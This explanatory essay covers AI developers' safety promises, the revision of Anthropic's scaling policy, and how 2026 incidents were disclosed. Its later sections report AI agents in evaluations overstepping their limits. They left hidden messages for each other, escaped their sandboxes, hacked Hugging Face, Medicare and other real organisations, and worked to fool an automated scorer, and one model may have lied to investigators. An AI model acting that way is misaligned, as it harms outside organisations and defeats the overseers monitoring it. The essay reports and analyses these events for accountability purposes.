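| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Palantir | 47% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Scale AI | 40% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' average score was 53%. Those that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing practices better.

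Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference is apparently due to Palantir, which received full marks by default in their tables because it doesn't develop frontier models. The average is 22.9% with those marks and 17% without them.

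Default marks also help to explain the best result, 92% for labelling AI-generated images and audio, because companies got full marks if their models produced neither. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way and would have scored 77% (20 out of 26) without those items.

### How a company could keep a promise and score zero

One of the 30 items is whether a company restricts access to its model weights to the staff who need it. Anthropic got no point for this because its published policy described tools for managing access but didn't specify that they restricted access to the weights. Anthropic could have restricted this access in practice and still scored zero, because it hadn't said so where the researchers could find it.

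Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores therefore show that AI companies published evidence of keeping about half of their promises, though they may have kept more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything. A company may also have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. But at least one company published enough to earn the point for each of the security items, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

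Some of the commitments would be hard to score even with full access to a company. The companies promised to protect children, but neither they nor the White House defined what that would require. Without a definition, even informed readers can't tell whether a company has broken the promise.

### What Anthropic promised about pausing

Anthropic was much more specific in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could help people make biological weapons, for example, would need better protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

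Williams and Freund trace an exception to these restrictions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. At first, they write, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception was much broader in the second version, from October 2024. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to press the US government to act.

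That is a big exception in an industry where several companies are building similar models, and Anthropic put it in a footnote.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, now lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep the ASL-3 safeguards it introduced in May 2025, which are mainly against chemical and biological weapons. But protecting model weights from theft by governments is now only one of its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

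News reports that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause were mostly right. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models capable enough to produce two years' worth of recent AI progress in one year. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay would last only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic itself decides whether either situation has arisen.

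In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it decided to go ahead. It will also publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. An outside expert has to review a Risk Report only if it covers one of these extremely capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

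Anthropic's changelog lists four more versions of its scaling policy between April and July 2026, so anyone who wants to know what the company currently promises has to keep up with the revisions.

### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for revising its scaling policy. First, it had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were ambiguous. For example, its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Second, governments had done less about safety than it had hoped. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone.

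Anthropic argues that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful developers and lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could just as well have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors, so a reader could fairly ask why it made the promise at all.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives a more detailed defence on the forum LessWrong. He led the work on the new version and is married to Anthropic's president. He always saw the policy as a first attempt that the company would revise, and never expected it to cause a long voluntary pause. He hoped the prospect of embarrassment would make companies work harder on safeguards, and he thinks it did. In his view, without the policy Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for biological weapons.

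He also argues that the pledge gave Anthropic's staff a strong reason to conclude that a model wasn't dangerous, because declaring it dangerous would have forced the company to pause, possibly for years. A strict promise about what will follow from a test result can therefore make the published result less reliable, unless someone outside the company does the test.

Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that."

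### Replies from people who had read the policy

Many replies to Karnofsky's post were about that impression. One commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. They had contrasted it with vaguer promises and encouraged him to hold Anthropic to it. Another said the change broke a meaningful promise that people had relied on when they chose their careers. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised that so few people could say who had promised them what.

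Participants also disagreed about what counts as a commitment. One maintained that the old policy had clearly set out when Anthropic would pause, and that the company's later change to the policy was a different matter. A critic answered that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the terms whenever it likes. The critic has the better argument on whether outsiders could rely on the pledge. But the same objection applies to nearly every voluntary promise, and Karnofsky's example of misuse safeguards suggests that a revocable promise can still change what a company does.

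Williams and Freund disliked the revised policy but came to like it more after studying it. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra disclosure. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer a company that admits its limits to one that makes a promise and ignores it.

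Three months before version 3.0, other, harsher critics on LessWrong had argued that Anthropic is untrustworthy and that its staff should demand stronger governance or consider leaving. They said the company's leaders had given early investors the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then released models that did. They also accused Anthropic of weakening earlier versions of the scaling policy without saying so plainly, lobbying against strong regulation, and making some departing employees sign secret agreements not to criticise it. The critics doubted that Anthropic's board, or the trust that appoints some of its directors, would stop the leadership from dropping a promise that had become burdensome.

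Some replies objected that "untrustworthy" means little without a comparison to other AI developers or to companies in general. They added that leaders sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and that the critics had mixed documented facts with guesses about motives. Others answered that motives didn't matter, because they wanted to know whether Anthropic would keep a promise when it had a strong incentive not to.

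Anthropic dropped an important promise for competitive reasons in version 3.0 of its scaling policy, which supports the critics. However, its public announcement and lengthy explanation of the change are evidence against the charge of secrecy. The new version also protects former employees' right to raise safety concerns in public.

The critics' demand for better governance still seems reasonable. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company can publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect. Giving the trust a veto, or requiring six months' notice before the policy is weakened, would make future promises harder to drop.

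### Who had trust to lose

When Anthropic withdraws the pledge, people who believed it lose whatever trust it had given them, while people who never knew about it have no such trust to lose. The table gives invented estimates of the chance that Anthropic would pause alone if its safeguards fell behind.

| Reader | Before version 3.0 | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never heard of the pledge | 10% | 10% |
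| Read the pledge and thought it was binding | 70% | 10% |
| Read the pledge and the footnote | 20% | 10% |

The middle row shows the biggest loss of trust. The best-informed reader had already discounted the pledge because of the exception, so people who know more about a promise don't always lose more trust when the developer drops it. Zvi Mowshowitz's post on the new policy includes an extreme example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, who wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader fairly asked where Yudkowsky had called it empty in advance, since anyone can claim afterwards to have been sceptical.

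People who believed the pledge may also trust Anthropic's other promises less. Those who took a job because of it had trusted the company as Mayer and colleagues define trust, by making themselves vulnerable to it.

However, many people probably first heard about the promise when it was withdrawn. PC Gamer's headline called it Anthropic's "defining safety promise." Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a binary trigger that would stop training, and Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that it had required Anthropic to pause or delay. A reader of such an article may conclude that Anthropic breaks its word, even though she never had the chance to believe the promise. She would then lose trust too, without knowing about the footnote that made the promise weaker than it sounded.

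In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz described a Wall Street Journal headline about Anthropic dialling back its commitments as oversimplified but not wrong. He reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some had given up on promises by AI developers altogether.

No published data seem to show which group lost more trust. Nobody appears to have asked people whether they knew about the pledge before February 2026 and compared how their trust changed. Ordinary brand tracking can't answer the question either, because the dispute with the Pentagon happened in the same week. The forum replies show that some informed readers felt misled, but those readers had more reason to comment than people who didn't mind.

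### Revising a promise or quietly missing it

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem over the next four years. In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune then reported, based on about half a dozen sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and that the team's share had never come close to 20%.

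If Fortune's sources were right, outsiders believed something false for up to ten months and learned the truth only because insiders talked. Researchers may have joined the team during that time because of the promise. Anthropic's readers, by contrast, learned of the change from the company on the day it took effect and could argue with the reasons given. Anthropic also changed its policy before reaching the higher levels, so there is no evidence that it had already broken the promise to pause.

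OpenAI's computing pledge also shows a weakness of scoring companies on their own documents. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for advancing safety research because it had published a framework for managing dangerous models. They didn't use news reports, so Fortune's article could not have affected the score, and the pledge wasn't one of the White House commitments.

Anthropic's open revision was more honest than what OpenAI reportedly did. But Anthropic had let people believe for more than two years that its promise was firmer than it was, and admitting this in 2026 doesn't undo the decisions people had already made. The two promises also differ in kind, because OpenAI could have delivered the computing power without any help from its competitors, whereas Anthropic might have fallen behind its competitors by pausing.

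Critics who want companies to be honest may find it hard to decide how harshly to judge a company that openly revises a promise. If they forgive every open revision, a company can make an impressive promise, benefit from the trust it brings and drop the promise when it becomes inconvenient, but if they are too harsh, the next company will keep quiet about its revisions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company can't keep a promise. If it quietly misses the promise, there is a 25% chance that somebody finds out and the company loses 40 points of trust. The expected loss is 0.25 × 40 = 10 points, so a company that cares only about its reputation will revise the promise openly if it would lose less than 10 points by doing so. If an outside checker raises the chance of discovery to 90%, the expected loss from a quiet miss rises to 36 points, and critics can punish an open revision much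 more severely without making secrecy the better option. This suggests that Karnofsky's wish for people to judge revisions on their merits and his critics' wish to hold companies to their word conflict much less when somebody outside the company is checking.

### Clear terms, an outside checker and a penalty

A promise is a costly signal only if its terms are clear enough for people to recognise a breach, someone outside the company can find the breach, and the company would then face a penalty it would rather avoid.

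| Promise | Clear terms | Outside checker | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Often vague | None | Reputation only |
| Anthropic's pause, before 2026 | Partly, but with ambiguous thresholds and a broad exception | None for the decision to pause | Reputation only |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023 | A figure, but no yearly schedule | None | Reputation only |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports, 2026 | A report every three to six months | Yearly check of procedures; review of contents only in special cases | Mainly reputation |

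Anthropic's newer promise is easier to keep than its old one, and easier to check, since anyone can see whether a report has been published. Anthropic probably wouldn't be fined under California's law for breaking promises that appear only in the scaling policy, because it has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties.

The promises of September 2026 are partly about letting outsiders check developers' conduct. On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that AI developers admit "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever others did. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

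Outside evaluation could be a strong signal, but much depends on who pays the evaluators, whether the company can dismiss them, and whether they can publish unfavourable findings without its permission. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports would be a good start. These reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for their income, and may criticise the company as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

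The pledges were less than four weeks old on 7 October, and no embedded evaluator seems to have published any findings by then. It will be easy to see whether the companies keep their pledges. If a journalist asks about access, even people who know nothing about AI can understand that a company promised to let inspectors in and didn't.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditor is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which included no way to check compliance. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding." Because all six companies signed, including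 one whose safety report had been weeks late, signing does little to show which developers are careful.

Five of the six had also signed the 2023 commitments, and those five averaged 71% in Wang and colleagues' scoring. If an auditor published its findings, a similar study could compare the companies' promises with what they did, rather than with what they chose to publish about themselves.

Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). If Clayton's job includes the accord, he could embarrass a company that ignores it, but the accord gives him no legal way to punish the company.

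## The Hugging Face breach and other 2026 incidents: who disclosed first

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers had to decide what to disclose after models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. A company that breaks a promise is usually the first to know, but the victim of a breach may discover it before the developer does, or a journalist may have the story before the developer has decided what to publish.

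### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI used a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents, which are copies of a model that can take actions on a computer. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

Some of the exercises probably had no solution. Agents stuck on them found a way to leave messages for one another, then reached the internet through weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, passwords and other credentials. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this or knew they were doing it.

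Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but it didn't know which model the attacker had used. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still didn't name a culprit on 20 July. At that point, most readers probably imagined that the attacker was a criminal gang or a foreign government.

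OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's security staff to the agents, which were by then attacking OpenAI's own network. The staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, and OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI realised what had happened when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

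OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally." A reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI caught the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack had ended a week before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's servers.

Other AI executives wanted more detail. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing. OpenAI promised a technical report. It published updates on 28 and 29 July, gave a talk at a security conference on 5 August, and released the report on 26 August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published their own investigation the same day.

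### What the August reports changed

| Question | OpenAI on 21 July | The reports of 26 August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When did it start? | During an evaluation, with no date given | Agents had left each other messages since May |
| Which models took part? | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model | Mostly an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol responsible for roughly 5% of the activity |
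| Why Hugging Face? | To get the answers to the exercises | Mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, according to METR |

OpenAI disclosed the most damaging new fact in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026): an internal team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signs.

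METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) added that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These numbers are alarming, but 700 is at most 3.5% of all the agents if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Most of the others never came across the messages, so we don't know what share would have joined if they had. Someone who hears only that 700 agents attacked a company can't take either fact into account.

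METR also disputed OpenAI's first explanation of the motive. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. They put most of their effort into getting around that check, which OpenAI had never switched on. OpenAI's August account mentions both motives but still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver. It accepts that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the answers.

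Forlini called the attack an elaborate cover-up. Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research was more careful in a summary of the investigation, writing that the agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and three researchers spent six days at its offices. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis. When the researchers complained that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data.

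OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the scope and terms of the investigation. It also limited the researchers to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also acknowledged that it chose some of its wording partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. This unusually frank admission gives readers reason to trust METR more, but also to rely slightly less on the report's wording.

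The researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* adds that the researchers could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, had lied to them.

A bigger limitation is that METR investigated only how the agents behaved, not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or OpenAI's own investigation was sound. Those two questions matter most to someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI. METR also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check it. Critics complained that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation while setting very restrictive terms. They wanted outsiders to have the kind of access air-crash investigators get.

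OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also says it used hindsight from the incident to improve how its monitoring recognises this sort of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on this incident is little evidence that it would catch the next one. A specialist might notice this, but no outsider has tested the claim.

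Forlini found OpenAI's report less technical than the one Hugging Face had published on 29 July, which included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI also left out the instructions it had given the agents. Those instructions would help outsiders judge how much of the behaviour came from the models and how much from the way OpenAI had set the task.

### Why revealing bad news first can help

Crisis communication researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation reveals its own bad news before anyone else does. Much of the early evidence comes from mock trials. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993), Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle gave mock jurors damaging information about one side and varied which lawyer mentioned it first. The information did less harm when that side's own lawyer revealed it first. The jurors also found this lawyer more credible,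 which seemed to explain part of the effect.

Similarly, Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found in *Stealing thunder* that people rated an organisation as more credible when it disclosed a crisis itself than when somebody else did. Fennis and Stroebe (2014) came closer to measuring trust. In the three experiments in *Softening the Blow*, consumers found companies more trustworthy, and were more willing to choose them, when the companies disclosed their own bad news than when a third party did.

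People may think a company that volunteers bad news is honest, because it seems to be acting against its own interests. They may also assume the news can't be too serious if the company is willing to share it. Finally, later coverage may seem stale. Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere (2016) found in *Is Old News No News?* that people paid less attention to negative publicity about a crisis when the organisation had already disclosed it.

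The first of these explanations is the only one under which trust clearly becomes better calibrated. If people stop paying attention after the first announcement, a company can benefit by publishing a short, early account and leaving the worst details for later. The news that OpenAI had missed warnings came out five weeks after its first announcement. There is no sign that OpenAI held this back on purpose, since it was still investigating, but anyone who had stopped following the story by August would not have seen it.

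Some evidence suggests that knowledge can weaken the effect of disclosing first. In *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (2003), Dolnik, Case and Williams found that the tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer told the jurors that it was a tactic. But those jurors had learned about persuasion rather than about the case, and nobody seems to have tested whether people who understand a security breach respond differently to early disclosure than people who don't.

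Security professionals expect companies to tell victims promptly, so early notice may do little to raise their trust in a company, while late notice may lower it a great deal.

### Four cases in a table

The four best-documented cases of 2026 each had a different order of disclosure.

| Case | Incident | When the developer knew | Who told the public | From knowing to public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
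| Hugging Face (victim first) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | 1 day |
| Three organisations, Anthropic (developer first) | April or later | 24 July | Anthropic on 30 July | 6 days |
| Three companies, Google (press first) | May | Late July | The Wall Street Journal and Google on 18 September | About 7 weeks |
| Medicare, OpenAI (late notice) | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | Australia's prime minister on 24 September | About 6 weeks |

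In the Hugging Face breach, each company was the first to disclose its own part. Hugging Face reported its own security failure before anyone else did, which is known as "stealing thunder". OpenAI didn't yet know about its role on 16 July, but it was the first to disclose it publicly after finding out.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look through its own tests. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

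The models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that it must still be in a simulation and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model eventually stopped. Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that newer models behave better, but warned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

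Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July, three days before it told the public. The two it reached at first hadn't noticed anything. It also promised to publish a transcript and was discussing an outside review with METR.

The post is candid, but it also helps Anthropic's reputation. It ends by listing ways the incidents were less worrying than OpenAI's, including that Claude used an open internet connection instead of breaking out. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. That description seems fair for the research model but less fair for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real.

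### Google's seven weeks

Gemini's break-ins also happened in a test that Irregular ran, and again a fictional target shared its name with a real company. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) had reported by 7 August that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all had incidents involving Irregular. According to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Irregular told Google about the Gemini incidents in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked.

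Google's explanation was that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find weaknesses in its systems. The comparison is poor because such companies have invited people to look. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, objected that models were going out of bounds and carrying out actual cyberattacks.

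But Google did tell the people who most needed to know. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google told the three companies and federal authorities, though Google hasn't said when.

Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that, until 18 September, Google was one of the few leading AI developers that hadn't disclosed a security lapse. By that August, Gemini and Claude had both broken into three organisations, and Google already knew about Gemini's break-ins, but anyone comparing the companies would have had a reason to think Gemini was safer than Claude.

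### An e-mail to the wrong inbox

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that holds statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The dates come mainly from government documents released in November and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

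OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but took another 29 days to inform the agency responsible. It then wrote to an e-mail address meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the e-mail, so the government was responsible for some of the delay. The documents also show that government staff were worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to, which gave the government its own reason to disclose first.

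Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach himself. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, he complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to notify the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. OpenAI had told the government that it spent the time validating and investigating the facts.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing and acknowledged that the company had to rebuild trust with Australians. He said he had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about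 incidents involving its agents.

Kwon also agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written to it. OpenAI had volunteered damaging information that it could probably have kept secret, which should count in its favour. But it had waited a month and then used the wrong e-mail address, which gave Albanese a good reason to present the disclosure as a failure. People who know nothing about computer security can understand both problems.

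### What early disclosure is worth as evidence

OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it, while Anthropic took six days to disclose its incidents publicly. Anthropic's disclosure is still probably better evidence of candour. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police and hired forensic specialists, so OpenAI had to expect someone to trace it, whereas the organisations Anthropic reached didn't know they had a problem.

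Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is candid, and that a candid developer always discloses. As invented figures, a developer that cares only about its reputation would disclose 90% of the time when the victim is already investigating, but only 30% of the time when the victim has noticed nothing. After a disclosure, the reader should believe that the developer is candid with a probability of

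Victim investigating: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53%

Victim unaware: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 77%

A reader who doesn't know what the victims knew would treat the two disclosures alike, or prefer OpenAI's because it was faster. But 30% may be too low for Anthropic. Irregular worked for several developers, and people were looking for similar incidents after 21 July, so the story might have come out anyway, as Google's did.

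These cases can't show how much the order of disclosure affected trust, because they differed in other ways too. OpenAI's agents defeated the barriers around them, whereas the models in Irregular's tests had an open internet connection. Hugging Face is well known to programmers and Medicare to nearly every Australian, but Anthropic and Google didn't name the companies their models had attacked. The Medicare announcement also came after two months of news about OpenAI's agents, so people may have been angry about a second offence rather than late notice. No pollster measured trust in each company before and after its disclosure.

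An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would test participants' knowledge of security, then describe the same breach to all of them, randomly varying whether the developer, the victim or a newspaper reveals it.

### The September polls

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed Americans in the four days to 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. These figures alone don't show whether the summer's incidents caused the rise.

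The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, the standard error of the change is

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points

The rise of 3 points is 1.6 standard errors, so it may be chance. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Even a real rise would be hard to interpret, because the August poll was taken after the Hugging Face attack, and by September an Anthropic researcher had publicly quit over the risk of human extinction. The question was also about AI's effect on society, and someone can think AI is bad for society without changing their mind about whether OpenAI is honest.

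Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Quinnipiac gave no earlier figures for this question, so the low trust may well have predated the incidents.

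Quinnipiac's September poll repeated a question from March, before any of the four disclosures. In September 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac described as little changed. If both polls had margins of error of about 3.5 points, a change would have to be about 5 points (3.5 × √2) to be distinguishable from sampling error, so the polls could have missed a modest effect of the incidents. Opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's community rose from 65% to 72%, but rising electricity prices are a more likely reason than anything OpenAI's agents did.

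People also seemed more worried about misuse than about incidents like the Hugging Face breach. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

No published poll seems to have compared the trust of Americans who had heard of these incidents with that of Americans who hadn't. The closest is a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That would divide the sample into about 881 people who followed the news and 396 who didn't, so the two groups' answers would have to differ by about 6 points to be statistically significant. Even a difference that large might not come from the news, because people who follow AI news may already have had different opinions of AI companies before July.
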